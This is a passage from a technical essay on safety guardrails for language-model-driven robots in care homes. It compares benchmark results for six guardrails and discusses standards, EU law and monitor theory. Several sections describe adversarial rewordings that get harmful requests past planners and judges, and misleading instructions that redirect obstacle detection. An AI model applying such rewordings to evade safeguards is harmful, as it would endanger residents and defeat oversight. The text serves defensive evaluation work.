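These collision figures include episodes in which the obstacle moved by just over a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. The rate of recorded contacts alone fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. There were too few trials to tell whether the filter reduces success.

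Better cameras would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In one condition, the filter had a collision rate of 22.4% with its own estimates of the obstacle's shape and position, and 18.4% when the simulator supplied the exact values. The filter still left the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximated how the arm's links would move, and both limitations probably contributed to the collisions that remained.

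The obstacles also moved at 5 cm/s, about a twentieth of a normal walking pace. The filter updates an obstacle's position but leaves its speed out of the barrier condition, much like the care-home filter that assumes the resident is standing still. Agarwal lists adding the speed as future work.

When no command satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal's filter logs the problem and runs the VLA's original command. This removes the protection when it is most needed. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a robot in a care home should stop instead, if stopping is safe.

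A user's words can also mislead both filters. The program that calculates the correction never receives those words, but the vision-language model that names the obstacle does. A misleading instruction could make the model name a harmless box and leave the person next to the box unguarded. Even without an attack, the model used a plausible but incorrect phrase in six of Agarwal's 624 episodes in one condition, and the filter guarded the wrong object. The safer design is to guard every person the sensors detect, whatever the instruction says.

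### Safety-rated functions

A laboratory can run a safety filter on an ordinary computer with an ordinary camera, and if either fails, the protection may fail with it. A safety-rated function is simpler and comes with evidence of how rarely it fails. Typical examples are:

- an emergency stop, which halts the robot when somebody presses a button;
- a speed limit, which stops the robot if it moves faster than a set value;
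- a force limit, which restricts how hard the robot can press against a person;
- a protective zone, in which a certified sensor slows or stops the robot when somebody enters.

A protective zone must be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. In simplified form, the distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system needs to react, T_s is the time the robot needs to stop, B is its braking distance and C is an allowance for measurement error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, a common engineering assumption, and the robot drives at 0.5 m/s. If it reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds over 7.5 cm, and the allowance is 10 cm, S is about 0.87 m. A zone of only 0.5 m would therefore trigger too late.

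Engineers commonly grade the reliability of these functions under ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, using performance levels from a to e. At level d, the function must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure per hour, or less than one failure per 114 years of continuous use. Level e is ten times stricter. Designers usually reach these levels with two separate circuits that check each other, so that one broken wire or chip stops the robot instead of disabling the protection.

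These rates mainly concern random hardware faults. For software, the standard sets rules on how developers specify, write and test the program. Neural networks fit these rules badly because nobody can trace each requirement to particular lines of code. Statistical testing is a poor substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a learned component fails less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of operation without a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days to complete those hours for each version of the model.

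Google's model scored 93.0% at detecting people within a metre. If half of its errors were missed people, a robot that relied on it and met one person an hour would miss somebody about every 29 hours.

Some companies now offer certified functions that react to people and objects nearby. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its fast industrial arm slows down when something approaches and has 47 safety functions, all certified to level d. This is the company's own claim, but the company names an outside certifier, SGS Fimko. The chip designer Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Nvidia's Amit Goel wants a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" to exchange information often. This could reduce needless stops, but messages from the planner must never be able to relax or switch off the protection.

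### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

Cutting the power to the care home's wheeled robot is a reasonable response to almost any fault. The wheels lock, brakes hold the arm, and the robot stays upright. It might still block a corridor or spill a cup of tea, but most of the danger ends when it stops moving.

A humanoid stays upright only because its software constantly corrects its balance. Without power, its legs give way. Mint reports that some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg). In the same article, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore says a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you." An ordinary emergency stop, which cuts power, could therefore injure the person who pressed the button.

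The safe state for such a robot is a stable position, such as kneeling, and the robot needs power, sensors and balance software to reach it. Relying on so many parts makes the protective function much harder to certify. If a controlled descent needed 50 components and each was available 99.9% of the time, all 50 would be available at once only about 95% of the time. The balance software may itself be a learned model, which again raises the problem of proving how rarely it fails.

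Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That should reduce the area in which it could hit somebody, but it could still injure a resident who was holding its arm.

Brandt, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, argues in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that safety has to shape the design from the start. He notes that some workplaces may require level e, which needs redundant parts and a fault-tolerant system. His company sells conventional robot arms, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses of humanoids, but the physics supports his argument.

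### The standards in late 2026

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011 in February 2025. The revision states functional-safety requirements more explicitly (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025) and absorbs a separate document on robots that work alongside people (The Robot Report). Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers robots in industrial settings from installation to decommissioning, and no part of the standard was written for care homes.

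ISO 13482 is a better match because it covers service robots, including the conditions under which they may touch people. A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 edition. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in mid-2026. The standard excludes medical applications, so a care home that wanted its robot to deliver medicine as well as tea would need to check whether the standard covered that use.

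Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, reports that most robot standards assume the robot is fixed in place or stable when standing still. BSI, Britain's standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover factories.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill the industrial part of this gap. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that national experts review. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than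 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and set minimum performance levels, such as a 90% success rate for grasping a rigid object with one arm. A robot could meet these targets and still have no protection outside its planner.

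ISO's summaries of the service-robot and balancing-robot standards don't mention learned components. Under the general approach of ISO 13849-1, a safety function must reach its required level whatever technology it uses. That requirement gives designers a strong reason to use something simpler than a neural network for the emergency stop, though it doesn't ban neural networks.

### What EU law requires

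Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer demands them. In Europe the most relevant law is the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the regulation among the laws related to the new edition of ISO 13482 but doesn't mark the standard as harmonised, so for now following it wouldn't give a manufacturer that presumption.

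If a system performs a safety function using machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", the Regulation requires the manufacturer to involve an independent assessment body rather than certify it alone. A control system with self-evolving behaviour that is designed to work autonomously must also keep the machine within a defined task and space, and let people correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Safety software must record data on its decisions. Manufacturers may dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before sale.

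The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of products that need outside assessment under listed EU laws. The developer must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the system suitably accurate and robust. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness but doesn't require them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Both dates come after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

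Neither law explicitly requires a guardrail outside a language-model planner. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because it requires that faults and logic errors in the control system not lead to dangerous situations and that the emergency stop work in every operating mode. A manufacturer would struggle to demonstrate either if the stop happened only when a language model triggered it.

The rules on learned components also give manufacturers an incentive to keep the planner separate from the safety functions. If conventional, certified hardware performs those functions, the manufacturer can argue that the planner doesn't perform any and avoid the extra assessment. This would encourage external protection against collisions, but it might also leave the planner's decisions about hot drinks and medicines with little outside scrutiny.

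### A safe movement with the wrong medicine

Suppose the care home does let its robot deliver medicine, and the planner confuses two residents:

```
goto(medicine_room)
pick(pills_room_9)
goto(room_4)
handover(pills_room_9, resident)
```

The robot brings the resident in room 4 somebody else's pills, and the resident takes them. It drives slowly, keeps its distance from people in the corridor and moves its arm gently when it offers the pills. The barrier function stays positive throughout, and the robot exceeds no force or speed limit. The emergency stop works, but nobody sees a reason to press it.

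Limits on motion can't stop a robot from giving a resident someone else's pills, because nothing in its positions, speeds or forces distinguishes one resident's pills from another's. A semantic filter has a label such as "pill bottle", but it would also need the patient's name. A plan-level rule can catch the error much more easily, before the robot moves, by comparing the name on the prescription with the person receiving the pills.

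A robot can follow a correct plan to bring a resident the right pills and still drive into her. Checks on the plan and limits on motion protect against largely different hazards, so neither can replace the other.

### The case for several layers

Kim and colleagues argue more generally that no guardrail confined to the model, or to one level of the robot's software, can provide all three kinds of safety.

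Kim and colleagues argue mainly against those who would put safety inside the model. They accept that training can greatly improve a model's usual behaviour, but object that it leaves nothing between a bad decision and the motors when the robot meets a hazard it hasn't been prepared for. They also object to a single learned guardrail that covers everything, because serious accidents are rare in the data and safety requirements change after training.

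They also reject relying on a single type of external guardrail. Motion filters can't recognise harmful intent or a mistaken task. Judges and other checks on decisions can't guarantee safe movement, and those that use language models can be misled. Systems that learn what people want can make a robot more pleasant to live with, but they can't set hard limits because people's wishes are ambiguous and change.

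Their alternative uses monitors to assess the robot's perception, plans and commands, and two gates to act on the results. A decision gate blocks bad plans, and an action gate corrects or stops unsafe movements, even when they come from an approved plan.

Adding layers can make a robot too cautious, because each layer may respond separately to the same risk. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan as a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze while holding the pan. They propose that the monitor should instead increase the distance that the motion filter keeps, for example from 0.3 m for an ordinary object to 1.0 m for a hot one. The robot could then slow down, go around the child and put the pan somewhere safe.

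With α = 1 per second and the child standing still 1.5 m away, the barrier function allows an approach speed of 1.2 m/s with the ordinary distance and 0.5 m/s with the larger one. This makes the filter depend partly on the monitor, because the filter will use the ordinary distance if the monitor fails to recognise that the pan is hot. The monitor should therefore be able to enlarge the distance but never reduce it below a fixed minimum.

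This position paper tests none of its proposals on a robot. Its examples show convincingly that each type of guardrail misses something, which supports using more than one. They don't show that this design would work, or how often its layers would stop a robot unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues also admit that guardrails built on large models may share the planner's errors and respond slowly. They suggest letting the motion filter act cautiously while a slower check finishes.

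Google DeepMind gives similar advice in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot itself. It recommends that developers add a reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, protective functions designed for the particular hardware, and low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force. The company has tested this VLA mainly on stationary robots with two arms, and says its evaluation doesn't cover the risks of mobile robots.

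On its safety page, Google DeepMind compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice should cover. This works only if the holes are in different places, which is doubtful when a Gemini reasoning model supervises a related Google VLA. Controllers and certified hardware are more independent, but Google DeepMind doesn't supply that hardware with its models, and on the same page it makes users responsible for operating the models and their equipment safely. In a care home, the company that builds or installs the robot therefore has to provide the protection closest to the residents.

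## How external guardrails compare under the same test

A care home can't choose an external guardrail by comparing the developers' own results, because each team picked its own tasks, robot and attacks. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, a different team from those that built AgentSpec and MADRA, released a preprint comparing six guardrails directly. They attached each guardrail in turn to the same simulated household robot and gave the robot the same requests each time.

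### The test

The requests come from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 300 harmful household tasks and 300 harmless ones of about the same length. The harmful tasks cover ten kinds of hazard, five to people and five to property, and most state the harm directly, such as "Break the Vase". The robot has 17 skills.

Wang and colleagues reworded the harmful requests in five adversarial ways, all meant to get past a model's refusals. They ran everything twice, first with GPT-4o as the planner and then with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025. They used five measures:

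- The *bypass rate* is the share of harmful requests on which the guardrail never intervenes.
- The *hazard success rate* is the share of harmful requests that end in the harmful outcome.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly stops.
- The *task completion rate* is the share of harmless requests that the robot completes.
- The *latency ratio* is the average time per task with the guardrail, divided by the average time without it.

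The hazard success rate is usually lower than the bypass rate, because the planner may refuse a request that the guardrail let through, or accept it and then fail to carry it out.

Five of the six guardrails are familiar: AgentSpec's hand-written rules, RoboGuard's generated formulas, the small judge EMBGuard, MADRA's debate and RoboSafe's generated checks. Meta built the sixth, Llama Guard 3 Vision, to filter chatbot conversations, not for robots.

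### Results with GPT-4o

The table shows averages over the five rewordings. Every guardrail in it worked from text alone. The last column is the guardrail's own processing time on a harmless task.

| Guardrail | What it checked | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.74% | – |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.47% | 35.55% | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 82.05% | 23.85% | 7.59 s |
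| Llama Guard | The instruction | 40.00% | 20.10% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 33.07% | 19.72% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | The instruction | 22.08% | 13.41% | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 22.81 s |

Every guardrail reduced harm, by anywhere from about a quarter with AgentSpec to nearly nine-tenths with RoboSafe. The results for Llama Guard and EMBGuard are too similar to determine from 300 tasks which works better.

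RoboSafe got its low figures by blocking almost everything. It blocked 91% of the harmless requests, and task completion fell from 64.77% without a guardrail to 11.33%. AgentSpec blocked only 3.36% of them and left completion almost unchanged at 63.76%, but it did the least to prevent harm. Llama Guard blocked 2.68% of the harmless requests.

Miss rates varied widely between rewordings, which the averages don't show. EMBGuard missed 7.72% of harmful requests under one rewording and 64.65% under another, and Llama Guard's rate ranged from 14.77% to 67.22%. The worst case matters more than the average because someone who wanted to misuse the robot would keep trying until they found a wording that worked. RoboSafe's highest miss rate was 16.78%, and MADRA's was 29.67%.

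RoboGuard's 82% bypass rate is inconsistent with its 23.85% harm rate. If it had let 82% of harmful requests through without intervening, roughly 39% of all harmful requests should have ended in harm (0.82 × 47.74%). Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboGuard sending rejected plans back to the planner for another attempt. That can explain the gap only if they counted a request as bypassed when RoboGuard rejected the first plan and accepted a later one. Their definition of a bypass excludes such requests, so the 82% probably overstates how many harmful requests RoboGuard missed.

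### Delay

RoboSafe made the average harmless task take 4.45 times as long, RoboGuard 2.77 times and MADRA 2.67 times. The other guardrails changed the time by 15% at most, and one version of EMBGuard shortened it, because a task ends early when a guardrail stops it. Early stops also lowered the average time for RoboSafe, which stopped nine tasks in ten but was still the slowest.

These ratios would be much smaller on a real robot. Judging from the seconds and the ratios, the simulated robot needed only a few seconds per task without a guardrail, while a real one might take several minutes to fetch tea. An extra 23 seconds would then be tolerable, although the resident would notice the robot pausing for four or five seconds before each action.

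How early a guardrail stops the robot also matters. When Llama Guard checked the instruction, it stopped harmful requests after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot took on the same tasks. When it checked the plan, it took 30% to 88%, because the planner had to finish writing first. AgentSpec took 51% to 115%. By that point a care-home robot might already be holding the scalding tea, and someone would have to decide what it should do with the cup.

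### One thousand requests

Suppose the care-home robot receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the guardrails perform exactly as they did with GPT-4o.

| Guardrail | Harmful requests stopped (of 10) | Harmless requests stopped (of 990) | Harmful outcomes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| AgentSpec | 2 | 33 | 3.6 |
| Llama Guard, reading the instruction | 6 | 27 | 2.0 |
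| Llama Guard, reading the plan | 6 | 215 | 2.1 |
| RoboSafe | 9 | 901 | 0.6 |

About one in five of Llama Guard's alarms on instructions would be correct, compared with one in a hundred of RoboSafe's. Choosing RoboSafe over Llama Guard would prevent 1.4 more harmful outcomes but stop 874 more harmless requests, or roughly 600 for each additional harm prevented. Residents might accept that rate for a single dangerous skill, such as handing over medicine, but it would make the robot unusable if it applied to every request.

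Llama Guard does just as well on harmful requests when it checks the instruction as when it checks the plan, and it raises one-eighth as many false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that a list of low-level actions contains verbs that look risky out of context. For example, "slice" and "break" may well trigger the filter even when the task is ordinary cooking.

They also rank the guardrails by averaging all five measures with equal weight. Llama Guard applied to the instruction comes first and RoboSafe last, with either planner. Equal weights are hard to defend because a slow robot then counts as much as a burned resident. The tasks also favour a text filter, because most of the harmful requests are openly harmful before the rewording. Nothing in the words "bring me a cup of tea" would lead Llama Guard to block the request when the tea is scalding.

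### The camera image made the judges worse

Wang and colleagues also ran Llama Guard and EMBGuard with the robot's camera image added to the text. Both missed more harmful requests with the image than with text alone, although a picture of the scene should help in judging them.

| Judge | What it checked | Bypass rate, text only | Bypass rate, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | The instruction | 40.00% | 54.46% |
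| Llama Guard | The plan | 44.42% | 66.11% |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 33.07% | 64.07% |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 38.04% | 66.23% |

The same thing happened with DeepSeek as the planner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the picture may bias the judge towards a "safe" verdict because it shows mostly ordinary household objects.

The judges did become more lenient overall. On plans, adding the image cut Llama Guard's false positives from 21.67% to 11.71% and EMBGuard's from 31.10% to 19.40%. But the judges also seem to have become worse at telling harmful plans from harmless ones. With text alone, EMBGuard stopped 62% of harmful plans and 31% of harmless ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. With the image, that gap shrank to 14 points, and Llama Guard's shrank from 34 to 22.

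This doesn't prove that judges should ignore camera images. Choi and colleagues trained EMBGuard to compare one proposed action with an image of that moment, but the benchmark gave it a whole instruction or a whole plan. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters with a plan that lights a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe when compared with the first image, but the combination starts a fire. Chen, Miao and colleagues trained their judge on whole plans paired with images, and they report 87.15% accuracy on their own test plans, half of which are safe. That judge wasn't among the six guardrails, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether better training would fix the problem.

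### The same guardrails with another planner

| Guardrail with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.91% | – |
| AgentSpec | 79.86% | 31.56% | 3.68% |
| MADRA, reading the instruction | 47.91% | 24.60% | 5.67% |
| RoboGuard | 92.67% | 23.70% | 3.34% |
| Llama Guard, reading the instruction | 40.31% | 17.69% | 2.68% |
| EMBGuard, reading the instruction | 32.06% | 17.47% | 18.06% |
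| RoboSafe | 22.54% | 15.07% | 74.92% |

Llama Guard, EMBGuard and AgentSpec performed much as before. The bypass rate tripled for RoboSafe and more than doubled for MADRA, though RoboSafe still stopped three-quarters of harmless requests.

MADRA's decline when the planner changed is odd, because MADRA gives its verdict before the planner starts. Four of the five rewordings came from methods that didn't depend on the planner, and Llama Guard's bypass rates on those four changed by less than half a percentage point. MADRA's bypass rate on one of them rose from 29.67% to 61.33%. Wang and colleagues blame attacks tailored to each planner, but as they describe the attacks, that explanation could apply only to the fifth rewording. A likelier cause is that they changed the model running MADRA's debate along with the planner, though this is a guess because they don't name the models behind MADRA,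 RoboGuard or RoboSafe. The omission is serious for a buyer, because the score may depend as much on the model as on the guardrail.

### Why RoboGuard and RoboSafe did worse than in their developers' tests

The table compares harmful outcomes under adversarial rewording.

| Test | Harm without the guardrail | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, developers' test | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboGuard, benchmark with GPT-4o | 47.74% | 23.85% |
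| RoboSafe, developers' test | 86.9% | 5.2% |
| RoboSafe, benchmark with GPT-4o | 47.74% | 5.75% |

RoboGuard prevented about 98% of the harm in one test and half of it in the other. The tasks in the two tests had little in common. Ravichandran and colleagues used a wheeled robot that drives around and inspects things, while the benchmark robot also pours, slices and breaks things.

The rules may matter even more. Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. None of them protects property, so a plan to smash a vase in an empty room would pass. Half of SafeAgentBench's hazard types concern property. Wang and colleagues don't list the rules they used. If they kept the original three, many of the misses are weak evidence about RoboGuard's method, and a fourth rule protecting property might have prevented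 them.

RoboGuard also depends on its scene model. Yin and colleagues withhold a scene model and the contents of closed containers from the planners in their simulator so that the tasks aren't too easy. Wang and colleagues must have built a substitute scene model for RoboGuard, but they don't describe it. If it recorded little beyond names and places, RoboGuard's constraints would have been weaker.

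By contrast, RoboSafe's protection held up, but a false positive rate of 91% undermined its usefulness. Its developers also used SafeAgentBench tasks and GPT-4o planners, but *RoboSafe* reports a drop of only about seven points in harmless completion. The two teams plainly measured completion differently, since their figures differ by more than 30 points even without a guardrail, but that can't account for the high false positive rate.

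The developers' version of RoboSafe runs Gemini 2.5 Flash on camera images and takes its starting examples from SafeAgentBench itself. Wang and colleagues ran it on text alone, with a model they don't name. Without pictures, the model may have treated objects it had no information about as dangerous. This is an inference that only a rerun with the original settings could confirm.

Checking every action may also have contributed. As with EMBGuard, errors add up over a task. If the errors are independent, wrongly stopping 38% of safe steps would be enough to stop 91% of five-step tasks. Another filter that checks each step with a language model did similarly badly in RoboSafe's tests, cutting harm to 7.6% but leaving only 24.1% of harmless tasks completed.

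Wang and colleagues measured 22.81 seconds per task, which also supports the suspicion that the developers' figure of 0.02 seconds per action left out the model's reasoning time.

AgentSpec's results can depend heavily on who writes the rules. All three teams that tested it used SafeAgentBench tasks. Its developers, who wrote rules for the benchmark's hazards, reported no completed hazards. RoboSafe's developers found that 66.2% of hazardous tasks still succeeded, and Wang and colleagues found that 35.55% did under adversarial rewording.

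Neither RoboGuard's nor RoboSafe's developers appear to have replied publicly, which isn't surprising so soon after the release.

### What the simulated home leaves out

Nobody spoke to the robot, so the results don't cover misheard words or strangers' voices. No safety filter or emergency stop was running either. Those protections might have prevented some of the harmful outcomes, although a filter on speed and distance would not stop a robot from putting metal in a microwave.

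The simulator can't represent every kind of harm. It has no "wet" state, for example, so it can't register water poured over a laptop. Wang and colleagues compared final object states where the tasks defined them, and otherwise asked GPT-4o whether the robot's actions amounted to the harm. Yin and colleagues compared similar scoring by GPT-4 with people's judgments and found 90% to 92% agreement. Because up to one verdict in ten is in dispute, a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence that one guardrail is better than another.

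Both planners are well behind the current leading models, and they often failed at tasks they attempted. Without a guardrail, GPT-4o completed only 64.77% of harmless tasks. If it failed at harmful tasks at the same rate, a planner equally willing to attempt them but able to complete every one would have caused harm in about 74% of cases (47.74 ÷ 64.77) instead of 48%. Newer planners probably refuse more harmful tasks, but they will also complete more of the ones they accept.

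Wang and colleagues tested each guardrail alone, so their benchmark doesn't show whether two guardrails that need little computation would beat one that needs a lot. The DeepSeek figures make such a combination look promising. If Llama Guard and MADRA both read the instruction, either could stop it, and their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 19% of harmful requests and wrongly stop at most 8.4% of harmless ones. RoboSafe alone missed 22.54% and wrongly stopped 74.92%. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice the pair would miss more than 19%.

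### A second comparison

In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared RoboGuard with a much simpler defence, a safety prompt written by Google researchers. The planner was Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a newer model than either of Wang's, and it only had to accept or refuse each request. The test used 590 images of robot and driving scenes, each paired with a harmful and a harmless request, and four kinds of adversarial rewording. The table averages the results across the six sets of images, counting each set equally.

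| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 93.7% |
| Safety prompt | 65.9% | 97.8% |
| RoboGuard | 65.1% | 100% |

RoboGuard, an external guardrail with a formal checker, did no better in this test than a few paragraphs in the planner's prompt. For two of the four rewordings, the planner accepted the same number of harmful requests with RoboGuard as without it on each of the six sets, so RoboGuard probably never intervened on those rewordings.

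One reason, according to Yeke and colleagues, is that the system sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it turned a request into skill calls. A check that receives only pour(water, cup) can't detect that the water is boiling unless the scene model records the temperature. They also had to supply the rules and the scene graph themselves, which they describe as a best effort.

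The last column is a reason for caution because acceptance rose from 93.7% to 100% with RoboGuard, and a guardrail that can only block requests can't make a planner accept more of them. Adding RoboGuard must have changed something else, such as the planner's prompt or the way its answers were scored. The comparison is still useful as a warning that RoboGuard's success depends heavily on its setup.

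### Do newer planners still need a guardrail?

Yin and colleagues built SafeAgentBench to test planners without any guardrail. They ran nine published planning systems on GPT-4, with prompts that didn't mention safety. The most cautious system refused 10% of the detailed harmful tasks, most refused none, and the least safe produced plans likely to cause the harm for 69% of them. Systems that rarely produced harmful plans were usually bad at planning rather than cautious.

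Refusals became more common as the wording of the instructions became more general. One system refused 19% of the most concrete instructions and 48% of the most abstract. The harm is explicit in a phrase like "causing harm to property", but recognizing the danger of putting eggs in a microwave requires knowing that they can explode.

Those GPT-4 results are dated, but a better model didn't immediately fix the problem. In a later version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only slightly more cautious on the same tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) reran the benchmark with GPT-4o and found that existing planning systems still tended to comply.

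By 2026, models refused openly harmful requests much more often. The five models that Yeke and colleagues tested refused between 88% and 98% of direct requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 refusing the most. Part of the gain may come from the question format, since asking a model to answer "okay" or "deny" strongly hints that it should refuse some requests. Rewording the requests also undid much of the gain. ER 1.6 refused 88.4% of direct requests but 59.3% of reworded ones.

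Ordinary household tasks remain harder. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) tested nine models on tasks that were harmless in themselves but took place among an average of 12 hazards, such as a dirty plate or a metal spoon left in the microwave. When asked about one action at a time, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also labelled 22.7% of the safe ones as unsafe. When it had to write a whole plan, it finished the task safely 78.19% of the time, and no other model reached 65%.

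The models had a complete and accurate description of every room. A real robot would probably do worse because its scene model is incomplete. More than half of the hazards arose after the task was done, when the robot had left a stove on or a fridge open. A short formal rule could detect both of these hazards.

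## Which safety and ethical rules an external check can enforce

A rule about a stove left on suits an external check, because the rule is short and the check can read the stove's state. A care home also wants its robot to act only with consent, help residents in trouble and treat everyone fairly. The checks described so far cannot enforce some of these rules, however carefully someone writes the rules. Computer scientists began to work out why in 2000, for programs rather than robots.

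### What a monitor can achieve by stopping

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has information only about the steps so far. It can't enforce rules that compare one run with another, because a safety property judges each run by itself. It also can't guarantee that something will happen. In the paper's payment example, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it can't make the seller deliver.

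Halting doesn't enforce every safety property either. The rule that the robot must close the fridge within 60 seconds is a safety property, but if the robot halts with the door open, the minute still runs out and the rule is broken. Schneider makes the same point about limits on waiting time. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps, but it can't enforce a limit counted in seconds.

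A monitor can also enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one. For example, if it never lets a robot open the fridge, the robot can't leave the fridge open. However, the stricter rule also prevents harmless errands that require opening the fridge.

### Holding back and adding actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave monitors more power. An edit automaton can halt a program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions. A good one must be sound (everything it lets out obeys the rule) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule). Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that never let the robot move would count as a success.

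Suppose the home requires an entry in the medication record after every handover of medicine. This rule isn't a safety property, because a missing entry could always be added later. An edit automaton could hold back the handover until the planner also proposed the entry, then release both. If the planner never proposed the entry, the handover would never happen.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that this method fails when a check must decide on each action before the next one arrives and nobody can undo the action. In the paper's example, a confirmation must follow every payment. The check can't recall a payment it has allowed, but blocking the payment also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray proves that a check under these conditions can enforce only safety properties, and only those it can represent and evaluate. Letting the check substitute one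 action for another doesn't allow it to enforce more rules, though it may make the check less obstructive.

Robots often face this restriction. With Google's interface, the planner issues one call and waits for the result, so a check that held back the handover would be waiting for an entry that the planner hadn't yet proposed. If the planner writes its whole list in advance, a check can look for the entry, but the battery could still die between the handover and the entry. The home could instead require the entry before the handover, which is a safety property. But then the record would be wrong whenever a resident refused the pills, and somebody would have to correct it.

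The proof also assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. This is reasonable for an unsent email but less so for a robot, which still occupies the corridor after its action is blocked and may still be holding a scalding drink. Ray says such consequences need a different model when they affect what the system does next.

### When the check has to judge

The results so far assume that the check has correct answers to questions such as "is the tea hot?" The home may need a judge model to answer questions such as "is this resident steady enough to hold a cup?", and that model will sometimes be wrong.

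A judge that blocks more actions will usually miss fewer harmful ones but stop more harmless ones. Ray shows that, for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false alarms. No prompt or combination of judges can beat this limit using the same information. Better information can lower the limit, so a thermometer in the gripper may reduce errors further than a fifth judge reading the same text could.

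Small miss rates add up over a day. If a fraction q of the proposed actions are harmful and the judge misses a fraction β of those, the chance of at least one miss in H actions is

R = 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

R is 63% when q = 1%, β = 10% and there are 1,000 actions. The formula assumes that the actions are independent and that blocking one doesn't change what the planner proposes next.

An operator can set a judge's threshold using known harmful examples, so that its expected miss rate stays below a target. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a 5% target, every judge had to block every instruction. With a 10% target, one judge missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

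The 5% result is weak evidence about the judges because each calibration used only about half of the 35 harmful examples, fewer than the minimum of 19 that the standard formula for this method requires to certify a 5% miss rate. A care home would have the same problem, since it would have few recorded examples of its own robot's dangerous plans.

Calibration also assumes that future harmful actions resemble the examples, but a person trying to get past the judge will make sure they don't. When Ray added a short misleading phrase to the text the judges read, the share of harmful instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

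### Four conditions for a working check

Ligatti and colleagues list situations in which a monitor fails. The rule may depend on something hidden from it, it may be unable to observe or change an important action, it may lack the time to respond, or the program may corrupt it. Schneider adds that a formal rule has to match what people meant by it. For a robot, these points reduce to four conditions:

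- *Access to the fact.* The check receives the information on which the rule depends, from a source the planner can't alter.
- *A usable rule.* Somebody has written the rule in a form the check can evaluate.
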